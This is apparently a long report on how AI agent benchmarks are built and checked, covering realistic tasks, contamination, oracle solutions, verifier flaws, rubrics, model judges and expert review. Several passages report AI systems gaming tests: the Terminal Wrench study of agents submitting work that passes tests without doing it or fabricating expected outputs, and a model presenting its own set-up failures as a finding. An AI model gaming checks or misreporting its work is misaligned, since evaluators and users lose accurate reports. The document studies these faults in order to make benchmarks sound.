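The *Continual Learning Exam* gives the agent more of the background that a colleague would have. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in the same role, and the agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one series, a chip team uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes matter for the team's chip. A colleague then asks on Slack whether one of the chip's counters can be trusted. Next, the agent adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares them for a security review, and writes a notice of known faults for customers who already own the chips. By the last assignment, the agent has a history with the project and needs some of it to do the work.

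The 120 tasks come with 23,981 real input files, and an AI reviewer's checks on drafts include whether the files are authentic. The 19 workplace applications, however, are simulated, and the colleague on Slack is only a message stored in a database. Unlike in most tests, records that the agent changes in one assignment stay changed in the next.

### What a stranger doesn't know

METR measured how much such background helps. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve issues (requests for a fix or a change) in METR's own code. A fix that takes a maintainer half an hour would therefore take a contractor between two and a half and nine hours.

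A maintainer already knows which file to open, why somebody wrote the odd-looking function in it, and what will break if it changes. A contractor has to find all this out first, which probably takes up most of the extra hours. Typing speed is unlikely to explain a factor of 18. Contractors may also be slower because they have less skill or less interest in the outcome, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes from missing context.

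An agent given a commissioned task is in a contractor's position, while the task's author usually has a maintainer's background knowledge. The author can write that background into the instructions, but then the agent gets in a paragraph what an employee picks up over months, and the task becomes easier than the real job. The author can instead leave the background out and let the agent search for it in the files. That is fair if the files contain it, but the task then tests how quickly a newcomer finds their way around, and a short job becomes a long one. Authors can also leave knowledge out without noticing, because they have had it for so long, and then the task may be impossible.

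The loss of context is smaller for freelance work, because the freelancer also lacked inside knowledge of the client. It is greatest for work by long-serving employees, which companies are also least willing to share. Brand and Burnham note that workers normally have to consider a company's policies, processes and strategy, but the tasks in every benchmark they reviewed omit these.

### When a professional accepts the work

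An expert can often see that a piece of work isn't good enough before being able to explain why. Mazeika and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to grade the Remote Labor Index with rubrics. An AI system's output could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They replaced the project-by-project rubrics with human judges, who compared the output with the freelancer's deliverable and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

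This uses the expert's knowledge without requiring anyone to write it down, because the finished work serves as the standard. It also depends heavily on the evaluators, who spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging projects that had taken freelancers more than a day. Three people judged each result, and they agreed 94.4% of the time. But the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, so nearly every verdict was a rejection. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the results at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative once AI systems produce work that a client might accept.

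Vidgen and colleagues used only rubrics, which record what experts can put into words. Each task has about four criteria on average, all covering things the work would be incomplete without. For most tasks the agent only has to reply with a message. One task is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a share price from a valuation model in the files. Any grader will reach the same verdict on that number. A senior banker would also look at the assumptions behind it and might send the whole model back because of one of them, but a check on a single figure can't reproduce that.

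At work, people mostly learn the unwritten standard by having their drafts returned. The *Continual Learning Exam* imitates this in one setting by telling an agent that fails an assignment which broad category of the rubric it missed and letting it try once more. Across 17 combinations of model and agent software, this raised the share of completed assignments by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Ignorance of the standard therefore seems to explain only some of the failures, though the hint gives much less detail than a page of comments from a supervisor.

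In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own employees' work, from designing graphics and writing short reports to planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI held the models to the same standards as its staff, so a full score would mean that it could safely hand the task over to a model.

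This arrangement avoids several of the losses described above. The organisation that owned the work also set the standard and graded the results, so nobody had to explain to an outsider what good work looks like. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that in that first round the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

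Some of the faults would be easy to miss without regular experience of this work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who had made the same mistake would immediately suspect the set-up, whereas a grader with a checklist would see only that the experiment, result and interpretation were all in place.

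Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a second round with newer models in November, in which none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre to the standard Epoch AI expects of a contractor. The same work can evidently pass or fail depending on whether it is judged as an employee's or a contractor's, and a task taken out of its organisation usually doesn't indicate which standard applies.

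The 17-point gap is the best evidence here that owner-graded work can reveal something ordinary benchmarks miss, but it needs a good deal of caution. The leading pair tied on Epoch AI's tasks in October, so the gap has appeared in only one of two rounds, and with about a dozen tasks, a few bad results can move an average by several points. The graders also all work for one small research organisation with strong preferences about charts and reports, and another employer might rank the two models differently. Employees might also be tempted to grade harshly when models are tested on their own jobs. But Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step, which suggests its staff are willing to admit when a model is good enough.

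Replacing the human graders with a model would have lost much of this, because the models in the November round tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

### Whether models have already seen the material

Tasks built from professionals' private files can still be contaminated, because professionals often make things for the public, such as an animated advertisement for earbuds. Mazeika and colleagues found none of their project descriptions in searches, but parts of some of the finished work were online, mostly from projects outside the freelance platforms. They keep 230 of the 240 projects private and block agents from certain websites during the test. Brand and Burnham note that archives and other sites may hold copies of a blocked page, but they expect the overall effect to be small because few of the projects seem to depend on a specific fact that an agent could look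 up.

A blocklist stops an agent from looking something up but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Staged projects have an advantage at first, because nobody had seen NorthPoint's files before the experts created them. Vidgen and colleagues then released all 480 tasks with their rubrics, model answers and files, which they could do because the worlds contain no client's secrets. After that, developers could train on them. Authentic work usually has to stay private, so it may last longer as a test. Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to replace those with private ones over time.

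The Ibex series shows that authentic material can be public. The processor design and the bug fixes that the agent has to compare with it are open source, and anyone can read the specification. A model has very likely trained on some of this, but it hasn't seen the question of which fixes matter to a team that froze its copy of the design years ago and changed the parts around it. That may be enough for an evaluation task, because working engineers also rely on public documents, and a test on facts that nobody could have known in advance would be less like their job. The risk is that the answer, or a solution to nearly the same problem, has been published.

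Models also learn expert knowledge from training examples that professionals write for platforms such as Mercor. A tax lawyer who writes both training examples and evaluation tasks will draw on the same experience for each, so her habits and favourite difficulties may appear in both even if nobody copies a file. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests using its dataset to train models further, but any developer that does so will need a different test afterwards.

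### What never becomes a task

Details that identify the client usually have to be removed before experts can sell a past job. Mazeika and colleagues blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They also asked freelancers for better copies of blurry or low-resolution input files. Brand and Burnham suspect that this kind of cleaning tends to simplify the data. In the design studio's invoicing problem described earlier, the script stopped because a new client's name contained an accent. Changing that name to "Client A" would protect the client's privacy but also remove the fault that the task was about.

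Other jobs are missing entirely. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team, and work such as search-engine marketing, where the results take time to appear. It also excludes most legal categories because they contain personal information. Freelancers had to confirm that they had the right to sell their work, which presumably rules out much of the work done under strict contracts. The sample therefore consists of self-contained, finished projects that a freelancer could do alone and was willing to sell for about $41.

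In the surveys behind APEX-Agents, by Vidgen and colleagues, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers reported spending only 47% of their time on the core activities that informed the tasks. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time.

Benchmark builders also tend to remove what AI already does well. The Remote Labor Index excluded content writing for this reason, APEX-Agents revised its tasks against current models, and Epoch AI dropped its charting task. This makes sense if the purpose is to compare strong models, but a score of 5% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't show that AI can do 5% of freelance work, because the sample excluded some of the work AI can do.

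Researchers disagree about which occupations an evaluation should cover. Sun and colleagues chose fields from the US government's classification of occupations, and OpenAI's GDPval started with the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake for anyone who wants to track the best models, since many jobs don't justify the price of using one. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks made with 14 specialised data companies. It covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but a study of AI's effect on employment would need to include the omitted fields.

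All these benchmarks claim to resemble real work, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Mazeika and colleagues compared their projects with 275 completed Upwork jobs and found a similar average length, but a task can take as long as a real job and still have unrealistic inputs or an easier client. Researchers could test the resemblance more directly by mixing real requests with invented ones and asking practitioners which are which, or by running the same agents on a job before and after anonymisation to see how much the scores change. Few studies do anything like this. The second test would require the original files, which clients usually don't want to share.

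## Oracle solutions, tests and rubrics

A task built on authentic files is still useless if nobody can complete it, or if its verifier fails good work and passes bad work. Authors first check for these faults with the oracle, their own worked solution.

### Two routine checks

Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write command-line tasks, requires two checks. The author first runs the tests in the unmodified container, where they should fail. The author then starts a fresh copy of the container, runs the oracle solution and runs the tests again, and this time they should pass.

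Write s for the starting state, o(s) for the state that the oracle leaves behind, and V for the verifier, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The checks require that

V(s) = 0 and V(o(s)) = 1.

If V(s) is 1, an agent can pass by doing nothing. This happened in TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, which counted empty responses as successes. If V(o(s)) is 0, nobody has yet shown that the task is possible. According to Abundant AI, tests sometimes pass at the start because the author's script never runs them. An oracle may fail because a missing package has broken the set-up, or because the solution itself is wrong, which is the hardest problem to fix. The two results are most informative together, because when a missing package makes every test fail, the untouched container seems to behave correctly and only the oracle's failure reveals the fault.

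Both checks run automatically, so an author can repeat them after every edit. Developers also run them on tasks used to train models. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) ran both on candidate software tasks and later regraded every failed attempt once, because a temporary fault can make a verifier reject a correct solution.

A verifier should pass exactly those end states that a competent person in the field would accept. The checks cover only two of the many states in which an agent might leave the container. They show that the verifier fails the starting state s and passes o(s), the state the oracle solution produces. The verifier may still pass wrong work or fail correct work that differs from the oracle's.

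A verifier can correctly fail the starting state and pass the oracle solution, yet still grade other work wrongly. In the design studio's invoicing task, a verifier that only counts the invoices in the folder would fail the empty starting folder and pass the oracle's invoices, but it would also pass the right number of blank invoices. A verifier that compares each invoice with the oracle's version, character by character, would also get both cases right, but it would fail an agent that put the date on a different line, even though no client would mind.

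The checks cannot confirm that the oracle is right, because the same person usually writes the oracle and the tests. Someone who has misunderstood a tax rule, for example, will put the mistake in both.

### Installing Windows XP

In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), a Terminal-Bench contributor and reviewer since August 2025, describes an unusually ambitious task he wrote for the benchmark. Its short instructions tell the agent to install Windows XP in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), name the administrator account `tb-admin`, make the machine's screen viewable over a network, and leave the machine running at the login screen. The agent gets the installation disc as a file and a small program that supplies the product key.

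The solution is much longer. Windows has to run in an emulator, inside a container, on Linux, and its installer normally requires someone to click through a series of dialog boxes. The agent therefore has to unpack the disc file, add an answer file with dozens of settings that cover every dialog, add scripts that create the account, and rebuild the disc so that a computer can start from it. If one setting is missing, the installer stops at a dialog box and the attempt fails. Otherwise the installation takes 30 to 60 minutes of the two-hour time limit. The agent has to keep checking the virtual disk until it exceeds a gigabyte and stops growing, then shut the machine down and restart it without the disc.

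Bercovich combined several checks because no single one would prove that all this had worked. The tests search the virtual disk for the hashes of 12 Windows files, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. A machine could have the right files and still not start, so the tests also compare a screenshot with reference pictures of the login screen. The structural similarity must be at least 85%, which allows for small differences in the display. A login screen doesn't prove that the account was set up properly, so the tests also look on the disk for the account's user picture, which, according to Bercovich, exists only if the set-up scripts ran successfully.

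The picture test is the weakest of these. The instructions ask for an account with a certain name and don't mention scripts, so an agent that created the account another way could do what the client wanted and still fail. Bercovich required the network view of the screen partly for his own benefit, because he found it hard to tell whether the installation was working.

Terminal-Bench 1.0 did not include the task because it took too long to run and complicated the logistics. Five attempts by each of ten models would need 25 to 50 hours for the installations alone, and every change to the tests requires running the oracle solution again. Several of Bercovich's other tasks were included, among them one about Windows 3.11.

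### Oracles that know too much

The author of a task already knows what is wrong and can easily write an oracle solution that depends on facts an agent has no way of finding. The tests won't catch this because they check only the end state, so Bercovich reads the solution itself. If it goes straight to the repair, he suspects that the instructions have left something out. He wants an oracle to first run commands that uncover the fault, then act on what they show.

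For the invoicing task, an oracle that goes straight to the answer would replace the broken script with a corrected one. An oracle that investigates would run the broken script, read the error message, print the spreadsheet row where it stopped and find the accented name. It would then recalculate the tax on February's correct invoices both per line and on the total, to see which method matches. Both oracles end with the same ten changed lines and pass the same tests.

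The difference matters if the author forgets to put the tax rule in the instructions. An agent could then learn the rule only from the February invoices, and only if the two methods give different amounts on at least one of them. An oracle that does the February calculation will show the author whether the amounts differ. The oracle that pastes in the finished script will pass even if they don't, and every agent that guesses the wrong rule will fail.

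Bercovich gives a similar example of an oracle that corrects misspelt invoice entries by counting the single-character edits between spellings. The method works because the task's author also made up the misspellings. The author could just as easily have chosen errors that the method misses, so its success is little evidence that it was the obvious approach.

An author can add a few exploratory commands for show after writing the repair, so their presence doesn't prove fairness either. They are more convincing when the repair uses their output, for instance when the script reads the faulty row number from the error message instead of hard-coding it.

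In ExpertCrowd-SWE, a benchmark of 100 software changes, each reference solution is a patch, a list of changed lines, so it doesn't show how anyone worked out what to change. Pigott's rules instead limit the sources of a task's difficulty. A task may depend on an unwritten convention that an agent can discover in the code, but not on a fact that appears nowhere in the code. Somebody still has to judge what an agent can discover. METR's bounty testers had no inside knowledge, so their attempts were a much stronger test of what can be discovered, but each tester needed hours of paid time.

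### Tests that fit only the oracle

Bercovich's rule for tests is that any solution that meets the instructions should pass. Authors break this rule when they write tests that check for features of their own solution. He has seen a test that checked whether Pandas, a library for handling data, was installed, although the task never asked for it. Another task required file permissions that let certain people perform certain operations. One set of tests tried the operations as those people, and a second set inspected the permission settings directly. If other settings have the same effect, the second set will wrongly reject them.

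Results that vary from run to run are harder to test. Bercovich never felt satisfied with his test for one such task, which uses word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers, so that "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should land near "king". In 25 runs of his solution, "king" was always among the 75 nearest words, but its position ranged from 1 to 40. A test that required it to rank first would have failed some of those runs. A cut-off at 75 passes them all, but it would probably also pass some rather poor models, and 25 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 11%.

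Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an AI agent write tests for each submission, using recipes designed by experts, so that the tests fit the submission's approach. This should fail fewer correct submissions. But submissions are no longer graded on identical tests, and the agent can make mistakes when writing them.

### What audits have found

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how much damage over-fitted tests can do. The benchmark's tests come from the original programmers rather than hired task authors, but engineers had already screened them. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept. For the 2026 audit, at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem an engineer flagged.

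The auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one implementation, like the function name `get_annotation` mentioned earlier. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. In one problem of the second kind, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often failed after correctly fixing the bug described.

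The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model, o3, often failed, and those are the most likely to have unfair tests. If the engineers' verdicts are right, at least 82 of the full 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. The sample also tends to miss problems whose tests are so loose that wrong answers pass, because o3 would probably have passed those tests.

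Over-fitted tests also reward models for remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, which involves Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly request. The model's reasoning shows that it knew about the parameter from Django's release notes. A better programmer who had never read those notes would probably have failed.

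OpenAI did check for loose tests, which let incomplete work pass, in its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of them. According to OpenAI, the engineers judged 249 to be broken, compared with 200 in a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher. The two reviews differed most on loose tests, which the engineers identified as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Such faults are easy to overlook because people tend to investigate failures rather than successes.

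Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a closer match for commissioned work, because its contributors wrote instructions, oracles and tests for the same purpose. Its organisers gave each task an average of three hours of human review and had an agent try to cheat. An independent researcher then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, oracle and tests for each of the 89 tasks and had it rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. Fifteen tasks got a 2 or a 3. The researcher checked these by hand, dismissed two as false alarms, felt unqualified to judge three and found real problems in the other ten, or 11% of the benchmark. At the time, the researcher was a fellow at a company with its own software for such audits, and so had some interest in finding faults.

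In one of the faulty tasks, the agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version, but the tests check only the contents of the files, not whether the agent merged them. In another, the agent must write a pattern that finds network addresses in a log. The instructions exclude addresses with a leading zero in any of their numbers, such as 10.0.01.7. The oracle wrongly accepts some of these addresses but still passes, because none of the tests contains one.

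Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, tested verifiers more directly by telling agents to look for ways past the tests. They ran more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, and a language model sorted the results into serious exploits, minor exploits, honest solutions and failures. Agents found at least one exploit in 395 tasks. After more trials, automatic classification and spot checks by hand, the researchers confirmed exploits in 331 of them, or 17.8% of all the tasks tested. The share ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across the five benchmarks, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 it was 14 tasks out of 89.

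In 2,243 of the 3,632 confirmed exploits, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but did no real work. In 1,071, it made up the expected output instead of computing it, and some exploits fall into both groups. An author can prevent many of these by testing with material the agent was never given, such as April's hours in the invoicing task. Other exploits relied on answers the agent could access in the task, or on changes to inputs, tools or measurements that the verifier trusted. Preventing these requires a better-protected environment.

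Task designers disagree about how tightly to restrict the agent to prevent cheating. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the agent works without administrator rights and can't open the folder that holds the solution and the grader. Bercovich would rather give the agent full access, because he finds struggles with permissions an uninteresting kind of difficulty. He accepts that this makes cheating easier, and he would keep the tests out of the container until the agent has finished.

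The *Terminal Wrench* figures measure how many tasks an agent can cheat on when encouraged to. They don't measure how much cheating has inflated published scores, which depends on what agents do without encouragement. Even when instructed to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 trials, nearly as often as it cheated (1,119). About three quarters of the tasks also came from a single collection, SETA, so the overall rate mostly reflects that collection. However, a stronger model might manage to cheat on some of the remaining tasks.

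Repairing benchmark tasks is slow. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks after users reviewed them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), two AI agents take turns, one attacking a verifier and the other repairing it. This cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to zero on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. A repair to one Terminal-Bench task does little for the next, probably because each task has its own tests and weaknesses.

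### Control submissions

Authors can catch many of these faults before publication by grading more than the oracle and the untouched container. Steunebrink recommends control submissions, which are pieces of work whose correct verdict the author already knows. ExpertCrowd-SWE, which Steunebrink co-authored, uses several kinds. According to Pigott, 35 of its 100 tasks come with an alternative valid solution that the grader must pass, 30 have a cheating patch that must fail, and 42 have a lazy patch that must score low. For every task, a change that only adds a code comment must score zero, which exposes tests that react to any edit.

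Extra patches test the grader, which should accept valid alternative solutions and reject patches that cheat. But more than half of the tasks have no extra patches, and authors can only submit alternatives they think of. An author who sees just one way to solve a problem will write tests for that solution and have no alternative to check them against.

Model attempts can fill part of this gap. When an agent fails, Bercovich turns the log of its attempt into a second solution script and steps through it to find out whether the agent or the task was at fault. ExpertCrowd-SWE requires task writers to run each task five times on a strong model and investigate if every run scores zero, because a broken grader can produce the same scores as a very hard task. The hardest task in the final set, a compiler extension, needs the same check, since all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. Pigott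 plans to have an independent judge check a sample of verdicts and to publish how often it disagrees with the graders. Until then, nobody knows how often the graders reject sound work.

ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, so its routine checks are stricter too. Every criterion must pass on the reference solution and fail on the untouched code, or an agent could earn points for doing nothing. Some conditions are true at the start, however, and only have to stay true, such as the project's existing tests still passing. These can't earn points under that rule, so authors make them gates, and an agent that breaks one scores zero. Authors can also mark a criterion as a blocker, which caps the score of any work that fails it. With criterion scores cᵢ between 0 and 1, weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a cap κ, the score is:

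- 0 if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and κ if a blocker fails but no gate does
- Σwᵢcᵢ otherwise

In the invoicing task, the rubric might give 0.7 for complete invoices and 0.3 for correct tax. Correct tax might also be a blocker, capping the total score at 0.6 if the tax is wrong, and leaving the spreadsheet unchanged might be a gate. An agent that writes every invoice with the wrong tax then gets 0.6 instead of 0.7. If it also alters the spreadsheet, it gets 0.

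Gates need especially careful testing, because one bad gate can reduce an otherwise good attempt's score to zero. On a task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%. Pigott plausibly treats this as evidence that the gates worked, but a gate that wrongly forbids a sensible approach would produce the same scores.

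### Work with no single right answer

For a task such as writing a market analysis, the nearest equivalent to an oracle solution is the expert's reference deliverable, which shows that somebody could do the job with the materials supplied. A grader can't just check whether a model's analysis matches it, because another expert's analysis might look quite different and be just as good. Human judges can compare the model's work with the reference directly, as they did for the Remote Labor Index, but then experts have to grade every new model's work. Many benchmark builders therefore write rubrics and have a language model apply them.

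Steunebrink classifies rubric criteria along four axes: what part of the work a criterion examines, how it is checked, how the result becomes a score, and where the criterion came from. He combines this classification with fairness rules, a pilot with human judges, and control submissions. Other recent benchmarks show why each axis matters.

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did. Graders in *Claw-Eval* (2026) instead use records of the agent's actions, logs from the services it used and snapshots of the environment. A program can check some criteria against these, such as whether a file exists or whether the agent took a forbidden step, and a model judges the rest. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives model-judged criteria only 0.85% of the total weight, which works for code but would hardly work for a consultant's report.

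Criteria can fit the reference deliverable too closely, just as tests can fit the oracle. If the expert's report discusses three competitors, a careless author will require every answer to discuss three. In *LifeSearch* (2026), experts avoid this for recommendations by checking how thoroughly an answer compares the options and whether it respects the user's constraints, without requiring a particular recommendation. In *UniClawBench* (2026), each hidden rubric has a section on what the grader should not penalise, and authors specify how far a number may be from the reference value. *DuMateBench* (2026) has a model draft the criteria and people review them, then freezes them before grading begins so that nobody can adjust them to suit a particular submission.

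*FinProBench* (2026), a set of financial tasks, derives rubrics from professionals' deliverables and then checks that each rubric separates the deliverable from degraded or model-written versions. The check is sensible but somewhat circular, because a rubric made from a document will tend to favour that document. The main comparison of people and agents therefore uses a more general rubric for the professional role, made without the reference deliverable.

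Scoring rules can matter as much as the criteria. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), where agents summarise medical research, an agent earns 5 points for a correct conclusion and estimate together and loses 6 for a single invented citation. This reflects how a doctor would treat such a summary. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, passes an agent only if it meets every criterion. This is closer to how a client accepts work, but it magnifies the judge's small errors. If a judge wrongly faults sound work on 0.3% of criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect submission has about a 6% chance of failing a task with 20 criteria. *ShellBench* also counts a run as not passing if the judge finds a criterion ambiguous, so an agent can lose credit because of the task author's wording.

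The 0.3% comes from *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tested the judge itself with control submissions. For each of 109 criteria on financial spreadsheets, it paired a clean version of an expert's solution with one in which the task's author had planted a violation. The model judge graded each version three times. It wrongly faulted the clean version in 1 of 327 verdicts and missed the violation in 11 of 327, or 3.4%. The planted violations were unambiguous by design, so the judge will probably miss more of the borderline faults in real work. *EvidenceAgentBench* also gives the judge an empty answer and requires it to mark every criterion as not met, a check equivalent to running the tests on an untouched container.

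Model judges also tend to err on the lenient side when they grade real attempts. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored agents' work without knowing which model had produced it or what the model judge had decided. The judge agreed with them exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items, and the most common disagreement was that it gave full marks where they gave half. An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is lenient, so *BIABench* (2026), a test of analysing microscope images, separately checked whether its judge gave too much credit.

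These results raise a doubt about the rule for Terminal-Bench 3, which according to Bercovich allows a model judge only in rare cases where it essentially never makes a mistake. An author can show this by having several different models judge the work and always reach the same verdict. But the models will also agree if they are all too lenient toward half-finished work, and only a comparison with human verdicts would reveal that leniency.

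*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) needed about 500 hours of skilled human labelling to test whether models apply rubrics correctly. The study tried out several teams of annotators, kept the most accurate and trained them further. Simpler rubrics may reduce this work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that model judges agree with people more often when a rubric includes representative examples, and less often when it is too complicated. Adding a criterion for every fault an expert might notice can therefore make the grade less reliable.

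## Review, rejection and the errors that remain

Evaluators ask other experts to judge whether a task resembles anyone's job and whether its instructions make sense to a person who didn't write them. An oracle solution and a few control submissions can show that a grader works, but they can't show either of these things. The reviewers accept the task, return it for revision or reject it.

### Reviewers who read the task

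*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each consists of a request, usually with some files, and an expert's finished work. Task writers needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set.

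A model first screens each submission for problems such as a missing file, work that doesn't mainly happen on a computer, or a request that seems to need only five minutes' work. The author decides whether to follow its suggestions. A general reviewer then checks the task against the project's rules, and a reviewer from the same occupation judges whether the task is typical and whether a colleague could complete it with the context supplied. A third expert works with the author until the task is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* poster (2026) shows the author revising the task after each round of feedback. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

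OpenAI's researchers recruited their reviewers from the task writers. At first the researchers read every task themselves. They then trained people who consistently wrote good tasks as reviewers, and the best of these became lead reviewers who chose and trained others. Reviewers chosen this way know both the occupation and the project, but they may also share the writers' assumptions about what a task can leave unsaid. Another problem is that, after several rounds of suggestions, the third reviewer is judging a task they helped to write.

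Some tasks still had gaps after review. When experts from the same occupations later graded the work, they considered about 89% of the tasks well specified, 2% overspecified and 8% underspecified. In the underspecified tasks, about 110 in all, the graders found the instructions less complete than they would be at work. Faults in the reference deliverables also matter, because a mediocre one makes the model look better than it is.

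### Reviewers who answer the question

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 161 questions about scientific images, including protein gels, microscope pictures and maps of DNA rings. Its 31 contributors were mostly scientists with doctoral training. One expert wrote each question and its answer. A second expert, and often a third, then reviewed the question by answering it without seeing the first answer and justifying the result in writing. This took 16 minutes on average.

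Another reviewer checks that the image is realistic and the question is clear. Reviewers also grade the independent answers and some model-written ones, which helps them settle the reference answer and decide whether to accept a range of values. A question stays in the benchmark only if the independent answers match the author's or the experts later agree on an answer.

One question shows a Western blot, an image in which darker bands indicate more of a protein, and asks for a ranking of the samples, with ties allowed. The reference answer places sample 3 above sample 1 because its band measures 5% stronger, but four of ten models ranked the two equal. A reviewer who has already seen the reference answer will probably decide that the third band seems slightly darker and approve. If the reviewer starts with only the image, they may well answer with a tie, and someone then has to decide whether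 a 5% difference should count.

Missing information is easier to overlook for the same reason. A reviewer who has just read the oracle solution to the invoicing task won't notice that the task omits the tax rule, but someone who has to produce the invoices without that rule will get stuck.

A rough calculation shows how much independent answers can help. Suppose an author gets 10% of answers wrong, a second expert does too, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over five plausible wrong answers. They will give the same wrong answer to 0.1 × 0.1 / 5 = 0.2% of the questions. They will both be right on 81%, so if the organisers keep only the questions on which the two experts agree, about one in 400 of the remaining answers is wrong. If the second expert instead reads the author's answers and catches half the mistakes, without ever objecting to a correct answer, about one in 19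 of the remaining answers is wrong.

The real advantage is smaller, since experts in a field learn from the same textbooks and repeat some of the same errors. Independent answers also create work, because the two experts in the example disagree on nearly a fifth of the questions, and in many of those cases the second expert missed a correct reference answer. The follow-up discussions at VIALS can keep such questions from being discarded, but by then the experts know each other's answers, and the more confident one may prevail.

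Task length is the main obstacle to using this method everywhere. One round of independent answers to all 161 VIALS questions takes about 43 hours. The average task in the full GDPval set takes a professional 8.6 hours, so a second attempt at all 1,320 would take more than 11,000 hours and cost about $517,000 at median US wages, a pay rate that Patwardhan and colleagues consider too low for experts this experienced. Reviewers also can't check whether two reports match as they can with two numbers, and GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time when judging the same pair of deliverables. A second attempt at a long task can still show that the task is possible, which is why METR's bounty paid for one.

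### What rejection costs

Review makes each accepted task more expensive, because the organisers also pay for the ones they reject. If they pay for every candidate, and every candidate gets the full review, then

cost per accepted task = (authoring cost + review cost) / acceptance rate,

where both costs are per candidate and the acceptance rate is the share of candidates that enter the benchmark.

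*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of laboratory data analysis, accepted 98 of 647 candidate tasks, or 15.1%. Automated checks looked for missing information and for conflicts between the instructions and the rubric. Independent experts then checked whether the science was valid, whether the work was realistic, and whether an agent could pass by a shortcut. Tasks that failed were revised or removed, and those that passed were tested in pilot runs with agents.

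At this rate, each accepted task carries the cost of 6.6 candidates. Suppose an author spends ten hours on a candidate at $90 an hour and the review costs $300. Each candidate then costs $1,200, which comes to about $7,900 per accepted task. A quick check that rejected half the candidates just before the review would reduce this to about $6,900. If the organisers could identify the same half from short outlines, before the authors began work, the cost would fall to about $4,000. For its bounty, METR approved a specification before the author built the task.

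Acceptance rates vary widely. SaaS-Bench accepted 45% of its candidate tasks and JobBench accepted 71%, or 2.2 and 1.4 candidates per accepted task. Zhang and colleagues attribute their low rate to strict criteria, but weak submissions also lower the rate, so a low rate does not by itself show that the accepted tasks are good. A project like GDPval, which screens its authors heavily and then helps them revise, may reject fewer tasks and spend the money on extra rounds of review instead.

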